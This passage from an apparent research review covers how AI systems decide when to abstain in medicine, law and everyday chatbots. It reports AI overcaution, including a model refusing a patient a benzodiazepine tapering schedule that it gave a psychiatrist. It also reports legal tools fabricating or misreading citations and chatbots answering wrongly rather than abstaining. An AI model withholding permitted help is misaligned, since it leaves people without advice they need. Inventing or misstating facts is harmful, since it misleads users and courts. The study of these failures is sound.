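Moon used a single fine-tuning recipe for all training. Terven and colleagues tried reinforcement learning with three thresholds in the prompt, and coverage on TriviaQA fell only from 30% to about 25% as the threshold t rose from 0.60 to 0.95. They point out that if every sampled reply to a question is an answer rather than an abstention, changing t shifts all the rewards equally, and subtracting the average reward removes the effect. Their runs used just 504 questions, while He and colleagues trained on 30,000 and got one model to follow stated thresholds.

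### Grading and model size

Some of Moon's comparisons depend on what counts as an abstention. The main grader was another language model, Qwen3-30B. A simpler method searched the first sentence of each reply for phrases such as "I don't know". At t = 0.75 without the "I abstain" line, 13% of the replies were abstentions by both methods, and another 8% were abstentions by the grader alone. For OLMo 2, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3, the phrase search found almost none of the abstentions that the grader counted.

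This makes it uncertain how well the models' own decisions compare with P(True). On the four models where Moon could calculate both estimates, the estimated advantage of P(True) at equal coverage was about 10 percentage points with the main grader and 30 with the phrase search. The results with the "I abstain" line are much more reliable, because the main grader and the phrase search disagreed on at most 1% of those replies. Coverage for the tuned models comes from the phrase search, but their scores hardly changed when the main grader decided what counted as an abstention.

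Moon devised the transfer test, the four-threshold run and the comparison between the cutoff and the "I abstain" line after seeing the main results, so they are weaker evidence than the tests fixed in advance. Results from Terven and colleagues independently support both the transfer failure and the weak response to a threshold in the prompt. As t rose from 0.60 to 0.95, their untrained Qwen3-14B's coverage on TriviaQA fell only from 78% to 75% with the threshold in the prompt, but from 46.5% to zero with a calibrated cutoff.

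The largest model in either comparison has 32 billion parameters, and larger models may follow a prompt better. In three model families, the larger version responded more strongly when Moon supplied the probability. GPT-4o also responded to stated thresholds in experiments by Kumaran and colleagues. But size alone isn't enough, since the frontier models that Wang and colleagues tested barely reacted to stated penalties.

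## Clinical questions: acceptable error rates and the cost of not answering

Clinical questions differ too much to share one threshold, though medicine is the usual example of a field where a model should hardly ever guess. Mohamadi and colleagues suggest a penalty of 100 for medical diagnosis, which lets a model answer only when it is more than 99% sure. A wrong dose of a blood thinner can kill, and a pharmacist can usually look up the right one within minutes. A wrong entry in a list of possible diagnoses may waste only a moment of a doctor's time. Someone who has chest pain at night and can't reach a doctor may be harmed more by "I don't know" than by imperfect advice.

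### Error rates that people say they accept

Surveys on tolerable error rates mostly concern software that reads medical images. Lenskjold, Nybing and colleagues (2023), in *Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?*, polled the radiology department of a Copenhagen hospital, where a new program for grading knee osteoarthritis had just misclassified its first patient. On average, 44 staff members accepted an error rate of 11.3% from human readers and 6.8% from AI. The poll was taken informally at a morning meeting and included secretaries as well as radiologists, and opinions varied widely.

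The program's error rate in an earlier test was 13%. Human readers differed from experts on 10% to 14% of similar knee images, and earlier research put human error on general X-rays at 3% to 6%. The staff therefore accepted roughly the error rate that humans achieve on knees, but wanted AI to have a lower one than either humans or the program could achieve. They may have based their figure for humans on familiar practice without weighing the harm of a misgraded knee.

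Other clinicians compared AI with specialists instead of naming a rate. In *A survey of clinicians on the use of artificial intelligence in ophthalmology*, which also covered dermatology, radiology and radiation oncology, 64% of respondents said AI for disease screening should outperform the average specialist. For AI that supports a specialist's diagnosis, 80% said so. Harm alone would suggest a stricter standard for screening, because a specialist who makes the final diagnosis can catch some of the AI's mistakes.

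Patients also judge AI more strictly in some settings. Women interviewed for *Women's perceptions and attitudes towards the use of AI in mammography*, a Swedish study, were more willing to forgive a radiologist than a machine for missing a cancer. Two of them pointed out that a radiologist's bad day affects a few patients, while a software fault can affect everyone screened. By contrast, patients in *The acceptability to patients with macular disease to have retreatment decisions being made by artificial intelligence* cared much more about the error rate and a second check than about whether a human or a machine made the decision.

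Measured rates of clinical error depend heavily on which cases researchers count. *Incidence of Diagnostic Errors Among Unexpectedly Hospitalized Patients* reports that reviewers confirmed diagnostic errors in 16 of 146 cases, or 11%. The patients had used an automated system that took their history and suggested diagnoses. All of them later needed hospital care unexpectedly, so the rate for ordinary visits is probably lower. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) cites an evaluation in which physicians judged 5% to 13% of chatbot answers to real patient questions unsafe. Missed diagnoses and unsafe answers are too different to share one acceptable error rate.

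Cabitza and colleagues have proposed a framework for setting a "minimum acceptable accuracy" in medical AI. According to *Paper to Pixels*, this minimum depends on how critical the task is, how well humans perform it and what margin of error clinical practice allows. The framework doesn't directly include the harm from withholding a result, which can greatly change what accuracy is acceptable.

An acceptable error rate is an average over easy and hard cases, so it also differs from a threshold, which applies to each case. If the Copenhagen staff meant that no single AI reading should have more than a 6.8% chance of being wrong, they were treating one wrong reading as offsetting the benefit of about 14 right ones. The same calculation for human readers gives about 8.

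### Turning harm into a threshold

If a right answer is worth 1, a wrong answer does harm H = 9 and abstaining does harm A = 0, the general rule gives a threshold of 90%. If abstaining delays care and A is 4, the threshold falls to 50%. The harms in this table are invented, but they show how much the threshold can vary between clinical tasks.

| Question | H | A | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug dose, pharmacist available | 49 | 0 | 98% |
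| Drug dose, nobody available and a late dose is harmful | 49 | 9 | 80% |
| Worrying symptoms, nurse available by phone | 9 | 0 | 90% |
| Worrying symptoms, no other help tonight | 9 | 4 | 50% |
| Possible diagnosis, offered to a doctor who will check it | 2 | 0.2 | 60% |
| General information about a common condition | 1.5 | 0.25 | 50% |

A wrong answer does the same harm in both dosing rows, and the model may be equally sure of its answer. The thresholds differ only because one person can ask a pharmacist. A trained-in threshold can't adjust to that difference, but a stated or external one can if someone supplies that information.

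The consequences of abstaining also depend on what the system does next. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026) distinguishes two alternatives to answering: asking for more information about the patient and passing the case to a clinician. A question about allergies takes a minute to answer, while a referral may take days. A system that can ask should therefore have a stricter threshold for answering than one that can only refer.

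A doctor's review lowers H, but not to zero. In *Unanimously Wrong* (2026), Wang, Wang and Yang cite a randomized trial by Qazi and colleagues in which physicians' diagnostic accuracy fell by 14 percentage points when they saw erroneous suggestions from a language model, although they had training in AI and were free to ignore the model.

### Decision curves

Medical statisticians already have a method for reading a threshold as a ratio of harms, which Vickers and Elkin introduced in *Decision curve analysis* (2006). Vickers, Cronin and colleagues (2008), in *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests*, explain it with prostate biopsies. If a man would have a biopsy at a 20% risk of cancer but not at a lower risk, he considers a missed cancer four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. For n patients and a threshold t, the method gives each policy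 a score called net benefit:

true positives/n − (false positives/n) × t/(1 − t).

The factor t/(1 − t) is the error penalty λ. With right answers in place of biopsies that find cancer, and wrong answers in place of unnecessary biopsies, net benefit is the average score per question used throughout the abstention experiments. Doing no biopsies scores 0, as does always abstaining.

Vickers and colleagues used data on 740 men, 192 of whom had cancer. At t = 20%, doing a biopsy on everyone scores 192/740 − 548/740 × 0.25, or about 0.07, which is equivalent to finding 7 cancers per 100 men with no unnecessary biopsies. A decision curve plots the score over a range of thresholds. Here, a statistical model scored higher than doing a biopsy on everyone or on no one at thresholds from about 10% to 90%. Vickers and colleagues estimated that most men's thresholds lie between 10% and 40%, so a clinic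 could adopt the model without settling on one ratio of harms, though it would still need a threshold for each man's decision.

The 20% biopsy threshold can't be compared directly with the 90% answering threshold in the earlier example, because the first applies to the chance of disease and the second to the chance that the model's answer is right. The difference matters for triage, where a model advises how urgently someone needs care. Suppose that keeping an emergency patient at home is four times as bad as sending a healthy person to the hospital. The model should then recommend the hospital whenever the chance of an emergency is above 20%, even though most people just above that line won't need it. It should recommend staying home only if it is at least 80% sure that there is no emergency.

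A single threshold on correctness does not work for clinical advice. At t = 75%, a model that estimates a 30% chance of an emergency would withhold the advice to go to the hospital, because that advice is probably "wrong." The model needs separate thresholds for advising a patient to go to the hospital and to stay home, because missing an emergency is the more dangerous mistake. *IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) cites a test by Ramaswamy and colleagues in which a chatbot underestimated the urgency of 52% of emergencies.

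### Abstention on medical exams

Mohamadi and colleagues extended their penalty training to medicine using Qwen3-1.7B. They trained it on 25,600 questions from MedMCQA, a set of short multiple-choice questions, and tested it on both MedMCQA and MedQA. MedQA questions describe a patient and have a median length of 114 words, compared with 11 in the MedMCQA test set. Each specialist model had "I don't know" as a fifth option.

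The next table gives the MedQA results. Its last four columns apply the decision-curve idea. They show scores in points per 100 questions at four error penalties, which are calculated from the shares of right and wrong answers.

| λ in training | Coverage | Accuracy on answered questions | Score at λ = 1 | At λ = 2 | At λ = 5 | At λ = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 52.5% | 5.0 | −42.5 | −185 | −375 |
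| 1 | 75.6% | 56.6% | 10.0 | −22.7 | −121 | −252 |
| 2 | 26.0% | 72.8% | 11.9 | 4.8 | −16.5 | −44.8 |
| 5 | 5.6% | 85.7% | 4.0 | 3.2 | 0.8 | −2.4 |

The penalties worked on an unfamiliar kind of question, but coverage fell rapidly. The λ = 5 specialist answered only about one question in 18, and even those answers weren't accurate enough for a penalty of 9. At that penalty, always abstaining is the best policy if abstaining itself is not penalized.

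If each abstention carries a penalty of 4 instead, the threshold falls from 90% to 50% and the ranking in the λ = 1 column applies. The λ = 2 specialist is then the best choice. Always abstaining, which would look best if the penalty were left out, is the worst policy, behind answering every question.

On both exams, the λ = 2 specialist also beat the λ = 1 specialist at λ = 1, the penalty the latter had trained for. On MedMCQA the lead was less than one point, so it could be due to chance. The λ = 1 specialist did tend to abstain on harder questions. It abstained at least half the time on 292 MedQA questions, and the λ = 0 model got 36% of those right, compared with 52.5% overall. But this 16-point gap is much smaller than the 55-point gap in the mathematics experiment, so the model seems worse at predicting which questions it will get right in medicine than in mathematics. A model with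 more medical knowledge should keep much more of its coverage at the same thresholds.

Stating the penalty in the prompt had almost no effect until after training. Before training, raising the penalty from 1 to 5 changed the model's abstention rate on MedMCQA from 6.6% to 5.9%.

Exam questions normally include the right answer among the options. MetaMedQA also tests whether a model notices when the right answer is missing or when nobody could know it. *Medical LLM Metacognition Is Multidimensional* (2026) reports results for two OpenAI models on MetaMedQA's 1,373 questions.

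| Measure | GPT-4.1 nano | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 56.4% | 84.9% |
| Average stated confidence | 79.7% | 91.2% |
| AUROC of confidence | 58% | 82% |
| Missing answers recognized | 19.1% | 67.8% |
| Unanswerable questions recognized | 25.9% | 56.2% |

GPT-5.5 was much better on every measure, which counts against the earlier claim that language models lack this kind of self-knowledge altogether. It still failed to recognize about a third of the missing answers and 44% of the unanswerable questions, and its average confidence remained high when it was wrong. An operator can't assume a cutoff that works on ordinary exam questions will also catch these cases.

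Patients often leave out important details too. Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Abstain*, simulated this by having GPT-4.1 mini remove key information from questions in MedQA and AMBOSS, another set of clinical questions. They tested each version with and without an option to abstain. They measured uncertainty with conformal prediction, which lists enough answer options to include the right one at least 90% of the time, so a longer list means the model is less certain.

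Adding the abstain option increased uncertainty far more than removing the key information did. A clinical tool should do the opposite, since a doctor without those details might be unable to answer. Part of the effect may be mechanical, because a question with an extra option allows a longer list, but the effect also resembles Moon's result with the "I abstain" line. Machcha and colleagues found little benefit from larger models or from prompts that asked for step-by-step reasoning.

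### Eight matching answers can all be wrong

Wang, Wang and Yang measured how often a model's repeated answers to a medical question agree but are wrong. Their system asks Qwen3-8B each question eight times. If the answers differ, it retrieves medical documents and tries again, for up to eight rounds. On MedQA, all eight answers matched in the first round for 59% of the questions, and 13.4% of those unanimous answers were wrong. On MedXpertQA, an expert-level exam, 79% of the unanimous answers were wrong.

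In one case, a patient develops pneumonia after a week in the hospital for a stroke. All eight answers named *Streptococcus pneumoniae*, a common cause of pneumonia acquired outside hospitals, and none of the explanations took the hospital stay into account.

Their method, ProbeGuard, challenges unanimous answers by having the model search for evidence against its own answer, read the results and answer eight more times. In the pneumonia case, all eight new answers changed to *Staphylococcus aureus*, the correct option. Across three exams, the majority answer changed for 14% to 26.5% of the wrong unanimous answers and 3% to 5.5% of the right ones. ProbeGuard combines the share of answers that survive the challenge with a measure of whether the eight original explanations support one another. On MedQA questions where agreement alone is no better than chance, this score had an AUROC of 68.5%.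 The score is useful but far from reliable, because most of the wrong answers still survived the challenge.

The researchers then set cutoffs with Learn then Test. They tested 20 possible coverage levels together and required stronger evidence for each, instead of starting with the strictest cutoff and stopping at the first failure. The probability of certifying a cutoff that breaks the error limit was at most 5%.

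With an error limit of 15%, the system could answer 55% of the unanimous MedQA questions, or about 32% of all MedQA questions, and 9% of its answers were wrong. More calibration questions raised coverage of the unanimous questions to 89%. But answering every unanimous question would have given an error rate of only 13.4%, so the 15% limit hardly required the system to abstain. A 10% limit did require it to abstain, and even with the extra calibration data it could answer only 22% of the unanimous questions, or about 13% of all MedQA questions.

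A system also breaks even at a 10% error rate when λ = 9 and abstaining is free. The 22% coverage is therefore a more realistic guide than the 89% to what this small model can do under a strict clinical limit.

HuatuoGPT-o1-8B, a model trained for medical reasoning, got 6.2% of its unanimous MedQA answers wrong. At the 10% error limit, it could still answer only 41% of those questions. Its raw error rate already met the limit, so much of the lost coverage came from the margin for statistical uncertainty, which more calibration data could reduce. When the researchers combined calibration questions from MedQA and another exam, they couldn't certify any cutoff for either exam.

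### Specialties and patient groups

An error limit that holds for a whole exam can fail in one specialty. Wang and colleagues checked their 15% limit for unanimous MedQA answers by specialty.

| Specialty | Questions | Wrong before abstention | Coverage | Wrong among answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiology | 42 | 14.3% | 70% | 9.0% |
| Obstetrics and gynecology | 51 | 11.8% | 66% | 14.5% |
| Emergency medicine | 42 | 26.2% | 57% | 19.1% |
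| Endocrinology | 51 | 11.8% | 52% | 4.0% |
| Neurology | 37 | 10.8% | 49% | 7.7% |

Emergency medicine was the only one of 11 specialties above the limit. Wang and colleagues suggest that acute cases with several symptoms lead the model to make the same quick assumption in all eight answers. The evidence for this is thin, since it comes from 11 wrong answers out of 42. Even if every specialty had the same true error rate, there would be roughly a one in five chance of at least one showing a rate this high. An operator should still check emergency questions separately, because mistakes there are likely to do more harm.

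Neurology had the lowest error rate in the table before abstention, but it also had the lowest coverage. The score was apparently worse at identifying correct answers in neurology, so the system withheld many correct answers it could have given.

The same problem can affect groups of patients. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026), which isn't about medicine, argues that a model with a confidence cutoff abstains most often on the smallest subgroups, and that these tend to be minorities. Lower confidence is justified when the model has few examples of a group. Lowering the cutoff for that group would equalize coverage but increase its share of wrong answers.

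If a model is less accurate for one group of patients but its confidence score doesn't reflect this, that group gets more wrong answers instead of more abstentions. This could happen with older patients. Among the unexpectedly hospitalized patients, reviewers found diagnostic errors in 15 of the 96 who were 65 or older and in 1 of the 50 who were younger. These errors occurred in patient care, not in a test of abstention, but if a model were equally confident about both age groups, its error rates could differ in a similar way even when the average was acceptable.

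*Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* proposes separate error limits for each group, which would prevent this but would also lower coverage for the group with the most errors. That could be the wrong trade-off for patients who have trouble seeing a doctor, because A is higher for them and their threshold should be lower. Wang and colleagues report results by specialty, not by patients' age, sex or ethnicity, so their experiment can't show how large these differences are.

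### Harm from leaving things out

Exams give every wrong answer the same weight and treat an omitted answer as a lost point at worst. Gringras, a physician, designed *IatroBench* to also measure the harm of withholding advice. In most of its 60 scenarios, the right clinical advice conflicts with the caution that safety training encourages. The benchmark scores the harm of bad advice from 0 to 3 and the harm of missing advice from 0 to 4. Its urgency weights range from 1, where caution is correct, to 4, where minutes matter.

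In one scenario, a patient has taken alprazolam, a sedative, every day for three years. The psychiatrist has retired, the next appointment is six weeks away and ten days of pills remain. Stopping suddenly can cause seizures. Claude Opus refused to give the patient a schedule for reducing the dose in all five replies, but gave one in all five when the question came from a psychiatrist. It refused because the request was risky, not because it was uncertain, but the harm to the patient is the same kind as A.

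The harm of not answering is still hard to score. The replies to the patient warned against stopping suddenly and suggested ways to get an emergency prescription, so they were worth more than a bare "I don't know." The schedule was only a stopgap, because ten days is too short to stop the drug safely. Across five models, advice to patients scored 0.38 points worse for omissions than advice to doctors when Claude Opus 4.6 did the scoring, and 0.22 points worse when Gemini 3 Flash did. Of the replies that Claude scored as having some omission harm, Gemini scored 87% as having none. Gringras attributes this to the scoring guide, which treats a refusal as nearly harmless if it directs the patient to help they can get.

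In a larger test, *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) adapted 100 cases in which primary care doctors had written to specialists for advice. For each case, three physicians rated dozens of possible actions by how much harm taking or omitting them would cause. An error counted as severe only if all three agreed.

Depending on the system, following its advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of the cases, compared with 37% for doing nothing. By this measure, even the worst of the main systems was better than no action. But when a system abstains, someone usually still acts. Here the doctor would usually go back to the specialist, so the 37% is closer to an upper limit on the harm from abstaining than to an estimate of it.

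More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as failing to recommend an important test. The true share may be lower, because the automatic grader often counted an action as missing if the advice only implied it. Still, these results are a reason for caution about methods that delete uncertain claims from long answers. Deleting a doubtful recommendation removes a possible error, but it creates an omission if the recommendation was right. In consultations, the threshold for each claim needs to reflect the harm of leaving it out.

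An accuracy target taken from exams can't set these thresholds, because a system's safety also depends on how much harm its mistakes do. A model that is wrong 10% of the time, with 1 unit of harm per mistake, does less damage than one that is wrong 3% of the time, with 20 units per mistake. Exams also provide the relevant facts and a short list of answers. Science Media Centre Spain's *AI models are still not reliable for unsupervised medical diagnosis* describes a study of 21 models whose reasoning was still limited at the initial diagnosis.

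Even a right answer may not help if the person doesn't use it well. According to Gringras's summary of *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), language models alone identified 94.9% of the conditions in a trial, but people with access to a model did no better than a control group. Doctors can have the same difficulty. When Wu and colleagues gave 101 physicians some of their consultation cases, those with AI assistance wrote better treatment plans than those without it. But the assisted physicians often left out the model's good recommendations, and they still scored below many of the AI systems working alone.

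## Legal research tools: fabricated citations and incomplete answers

A legal research tool searches a collection of legal documents and uses a language model to write an answer from the results. The tool's mistakes range from inventing a court case to misstating what a real one decided. Sellers have long advertised abstention as a safeguard. In 2023 Casetext, a legal software company that Thomson Reuters bought that year, said its CoCounsel tool would answer from reliable sources or not answer at all.

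Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), a group from Stanford and Yale, tested such claims in *Hallucination-Free?*. They put 202 questions to Lexis+ AI from LexisNexis and two Thomson Reuters products, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI. They registered the questions publicly beforehand, so they couldn't pick the ones that the tools got wrong. Eighty questions were general, including bar exam problems and questions about how one Supreme Court case treated another. Seventy depended on place or date, such as points on which federal appeals courts disagree, and 30 asked for simple facts, such as the year of a decision. The other 22 had a false premise. One asked for a case holding that a pedestrian can be charged with theft for absorbing sunlight that would otherwise reach someone's solar panels.

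Legal experts graded the replies by hand. An accurate reply made no false statement and cited sources that supported its main claims. A reply counted as hallucinated if it contained any false statement, even an unimportant one, or cited a source that didn't support the claim. Refusals, irrelevant replies and correct answers without citations counted as incomplete. Another grader, who hadn't seen the labels, agreed with them on 85% of 48 sampled replies.

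### The results at two error penalties

The percentages in this table come from the counts in the 2025 journal version of *Hallucination-Free?*, whose text gives slightly lower accuracy for Westlaw (41%) and Practical Law (19%). The scores are points per 100 questions, with incomplete replies counted as abstentions worth 0.

| Tool | Accurate | Hallucinated | Incomplete | Accurate among answered | Score at λ = 1 | Score at λ = 3 |
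|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 17% | 18% | 79% | 48 | 14 |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 33% | 25% | 56% | 9 | −56 |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 17% | 63% | 54% | 3 | −31 |
| GPT-4, no documents | 49% | 43% | 8% | 53% | 5 | −81 |

Westlaw answered twice as many questions as Practical Law and made about twice as many mistakes. It scores higher than Practical Law at λ = 1 and lower at λ = 3. The order switches at a penalty of about 1.4, where both scores are already negative, so at any penalty high enough to favor Practical Law, a lawyer would do better to use neither. Lexis+ AI made 34 mistakes, the same number as Practical Law, and gave 91 more accurate answers. It was the better tool at any penalty, and its score stays positive up to a penalty of about 3.9.

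Practical Law gives more incomplete answers than Westlaw in large part because it searches different documents. Westlaw searches cases and statutes, while Practical Law searches only articles that Thomson Reuters's own lawyers have written about legal practice. Practical Law gave incomplete replies to all 20 questions about how one Supreme Court case treated another and to all 10 about the year of a decision. However, it answered 15 of 20 bar exam questions and got 9 of those wrong. Its results also don't fit the explanation that it is a version of Westlaw with a stricter threshold. A stricter threshold on a useful confidence score should make the remaining answers more accurate, and Practical Law's were no more accurate than Westlaw's.

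Westlaw's incomplete replies don't seem to result from a threshold either. Of the 51 incomplete replies, 36 were to just 50 questions about the treatment, author, year or citation of a case. Westlaw left 9 of the 10 questions about years unanswered, although GPT-4 got 8 of them right from memory. The answers should be in Westlaw's database, so the likely cause is how its search works.

Answer length also affected the error rates, because one false statement was enough to fail an answer. Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words and Lexis+ AI's averaged 219. If Westlaw had made mistakes at the same rate per word as Lexis+ AI, about 31% of its answers would have contained one. The graders found mistakes in 44%, so length could explain a little under half of the gap between the two tools. Misreading may explain much of the rest. Magesh and colleagues found reasoning errors in 61% of Westlaw's hallucinated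 answers and 28% of Lexis+ AI's. The most common problem in Lexis+ AI's hallucinated answers was a search that missed the best sources.

GPT-4's low rate of incomplete replies is partly due to its prompt, which told it not to hedge "unless absolutely necessary." The three legal products received only the questions.

### Newer products

These results describe products from the spring of 2024. As LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) points out, LexisNexis has since released Protégé and Thomson Reuters has released a new CoCounsel, and the audit covered neither. Both companies disputed the findings, and Thomson Reuters said its internal tests showed a lower error rate.

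A later comparison, *VLAIR*, found far fewer unanswered questions. Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI products, collected 200 research questions typical of private practice from law firms. In July 2025 it put them to ChatGPT and three specialized products, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage. Alexi failed to reply or said it couldn't find the right documents on 2 questions, Counsel Stack on 4, ChatGPT on 8 and Midpage on 11. ChatGPT sometimes said that it couldn't find a judgment but answered from memory anyway.

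The specialized products scored 78% to 81% for accuracy and ChatGPT scored 80%. These averages include partial credit, so they don't mean that a fifth of the answers were wrong, and they can't be compared with the hallucination rates from 2024. The questions named the jurisdiction to search, which removed one common source of error. Scores averaged 14 points lower on questions that involved more than one jurisdiction.

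Lawyers working without AI scored 69% overall, counting accuracy, sources and presentation, compared with 74% to 78% for the AI products. But the lawyers received fewer scores of zero. Vals AI suggests that they often gave short, correct answers that left out part of what the graders wanted. If a badly wrong answer does much more harm than an incomplete one, the lawyers' results could be better despite their lower average. However, some of the products' zeros may have been failures to reply, which should count as abstentions.

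The two largest companies, Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis, did not take part in the comparison, and vLex withdrew its product before publication, according to LawNext's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025). Vals AI lets any company withdraw before publication, so the published results may favor products that did well. The results are also more than a year old and are weak evidence about tools built on current models.

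### Invented cases and misread ones

The best-known mistake language models make in legal research is inventing cases. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), two New York lawyers filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had made up. The judge found that they had acted in bad faith, partly because they later made misleading statements to the court, and imposed a $5,000 penalty.

Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, keeps a database of court decisions about such material. It held about 712 decisions at the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By October 10, 2026, it held 2,184, of which 1,492 were from the United States. Vaquill (2026), a legal data company, counted 587 American entries involving lawyers, including 4 from 2023, 14 from 2024, 207 from 2025 and 361 from 2026 so far. Only 158 of the 587 recorded a payment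 of more than a dollar, and the median of those payments was $3,000. Some penalties are severe. In November 2026 the Supreme Court of Ohio indefinitely suspended a lawyer for dishonesty about four invented cases and for other violations, according to Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026).

The database can't provide an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings used AI without a problem. Charlotin also warns in *AI Hallucination Cases* that the database doesn't track every fake citation. It probably underrepresents subtler mistakes most. Anyone with access to a legal database can find out within minutes that a case doesn't exist, but someone has to read the case to notice that its holding (what the court decided) was misstated. A relevant authority that the answer omits is even harder to notice, because nothing in the answer points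 to it.

Lexis+ AI, for example, described the rule in a California case, *Arturo D.*, as current law while citing the later case that had overruled it. Both cases are real, so checking that they exist would not catch the error. Westlaw sometimes relied on an overruled case without citing it. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the software adds citations after the model has written its answer and leaves out those to overruled cases. If so, the software removes a citation that could alert the reader to a doubtful claim, when it should remove the claim instead. A federal court in Oregon objected to something similar in *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*. In its view, deleting the fake cases from a filing did not correct it, because the statements of law they had supported remained.

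Mistakes of this kind have also reached the courts through newer products. In the Sixth Circuit case *United States v. Farris* (2026), a lawyer used CoCounsel to draft two briefs appealing his client's sentence. The authorities the court questioned were all real, but the briefs contained three fake quotations and said the court had reversed a longer sentence in an earlier case, when it had upheld that sentence. The court removed the lawyer, denied him payment and ordered new briefs. The client, who had done nothing wrong in the matter, had to wait longer for a decision on the appeal, which shows that a legal error can harm someone who never saw the tool's answer.

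### Whether the duty to verify justifies a lower threshold

Lawyers must check what they file, whichever tool they use. The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, from 2024, applies this duty to generative AI. It says that the right amount of checking depends on the tool and the task, but sets no acceptable error rate. A low threshold might be enough for a lawyers' tool if lawyers caught and discarded the wrong answers.

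The argument holds only if checking is cheap and catches nearly every mistake. Checking adds two quantities to the general rule with harm H and abstention cost A: K, the cost of checking an answer, and m, the share of mistakes that the check misses. A wrong answer now does harm only if the check misses it, so with a right answer worth 1, the tool should answer when

q > (K + mH − A)/(1 + mH).

If the check catches every mistake and abstaining carries no penalty, the threshold is K. A lawyer for whom checking uses up half the value of a right answer needs a tool that is right at least half the time, even with no risk of filing an error. The next table uses invented values, with H = 19 throughout. Without checking, that value of H would give a threshold of 95%.

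| Situation | K | Mistakes missed | A | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyer checks that a case exists | 0.05 | 1% | 0 | 20% |
| Lawyer checks what a case decided | 0.4 | 30% | 0 | 91% |
| Lawyer looks for missing authorities | 0.5 | 80% | 0 | 97% |
| No lawyer and no check, but other help available | 0 | 100% | 0 | 95% |
| No lawyer, no check and no other help | 0 | 100% | 4 | 75% |

The duty to verify greatly lowers the threshold for suggesting a case that might not exist, but barely lowers the threshold for stating what a case decided. The lawyer would have to catch about 99% of the misreadings to bring that second threshold down to 50%. A check that is burdensome and misses most mistakes, as in the third row, raises the threshold above what it would be with no check.

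In practice, checks seem to miss many errors. The lawyer in *Farris* spent six hours working on the first CoCounsel draft and still filed the false quotations. The trial in which wrong suggestions from a model made physicians less accurate also suggests this. Neither gives a usable value for m in legal work. The hundreds of database entries involving lawyers don't either, because they exclude lawyers who caught the mistakes in time.

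According to Magesh and colleagues, lawyers who verify every statement and citation lose much of the time that the tool was supposed to save, but those who don't may neglect a professional duty. Longer answers make this problem worse because they contain more to check.

Software can do the easiest part of checking a citation, which is confirming that the case exists. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes free tools for this from the Free Law Project, a nonprofit. A lookup is better than a confidence threshold here because its result doesn't depend on the model's confidence. A threshold is more useful for claims about what the case means.

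A research tool can also help lawyers find cases even when its statements about them are unreliable. Magesh and colleagues consider the products valuable as a first step in research, and note that even an overruled case may help a lawyer get started. A tool could therefore use a low threshold for suggesting cases and a high one for describing their holdings.

People without lawyers account for 885 of the 1,492 American entries in Charlotin's database, or 59%. Hicks notes that they often turn to AI because they can't get a lawyer. They can look up whether a case exists, but may not know how to tell whether a later court overruled it or whether it applies in their state. A threshold set low on the assumption that a lawyer will review the answers would expose them to mistakes that the other side or the judge would probably be the first to catch.

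A very high threshold can also harm people without a lawyer. Someone with an eviction hearing the next morning may have no one else to ask, which is why the last row of the table has a threshold of 75% instead of 95%. Abstaining harms a lawyer less, because a lawyer can go back to ordinary research.

People without legal training are also more likely to ask questions that rest on a mistaken idea of the law. The audit's results on such questions were encouraging, with GPT-4 handling 20 of 22 correctly and Lexis+ AI and Westlaw 16 each. However, many of the false premises were as absurd as the theft of sunlight, and a tenant's mistaken belief about a notice period would be much harder to spot.

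## Everyday chatbots: default thresholds and how people read confidence

People who use a chatbot at home rarely state a threshold, so they get whatever rule the developer trained in. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) shows how much that rule can differ between two models from one company. On SimpleQA, gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% of the questions right and 26% wrong, and abstained on 52%. The older o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, and abstained on 1%.

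Per 100 questions, o4-mini gave 2 more right answers than the cautious model and 49 more wrong ones. The cautious model therefore scores higher if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than 2/49, or about 4%, of the credit for a right one. Based on later figures from Kalai and colleagues for GPT-5 mini and o4-mini, the break-even penalty is about 8%. Very few uses of a chatbot have a penalty that low.

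The newer model was still not very cautious. More than half of its answers were wrong, and at any penalty above about 0.85 per wrong answer, it would have scored higher by abstaining on every question.

### How far the defaults differ

AA-Omniscience, a benchmark from the testing company Artificial Analysis, can be used to compare models from different developers. The original set has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software, science and the humanities (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025). An automated system based on GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources and removed those that were ambiguous or too easy. Each question has one short, exact answer, which models must give from memory, without a search tool.

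The main score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so λ is 1. Abstentions and partly correct answers, such as "25" when the answer is 24.8, earn 0.

The benchmark also reports a "hallucination rate". This is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model failed to get right, including those it declined, rather than by all questions or all answers given. A model that gets 90% right and 10% wrong has a hallucination rate of 100%, because it never abstained when it should have.

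In October 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced the question set with a harder one of 3,000 questions. *AA-Omniscience v1.1* lists Gemini 4 Carbon first, with a score of 54, and Claude Fable 5.1 third, with 46. The table compares them with four models from the 2025 paper. Most of the percentages for wrong answers and for questions counted as neither right nor wrong are calculated from the published scores and rates, so they are approximate and may not add up to 100%.

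| Model | Question set | Right | Wrong | Abstained or partly right | Hallucination rate | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
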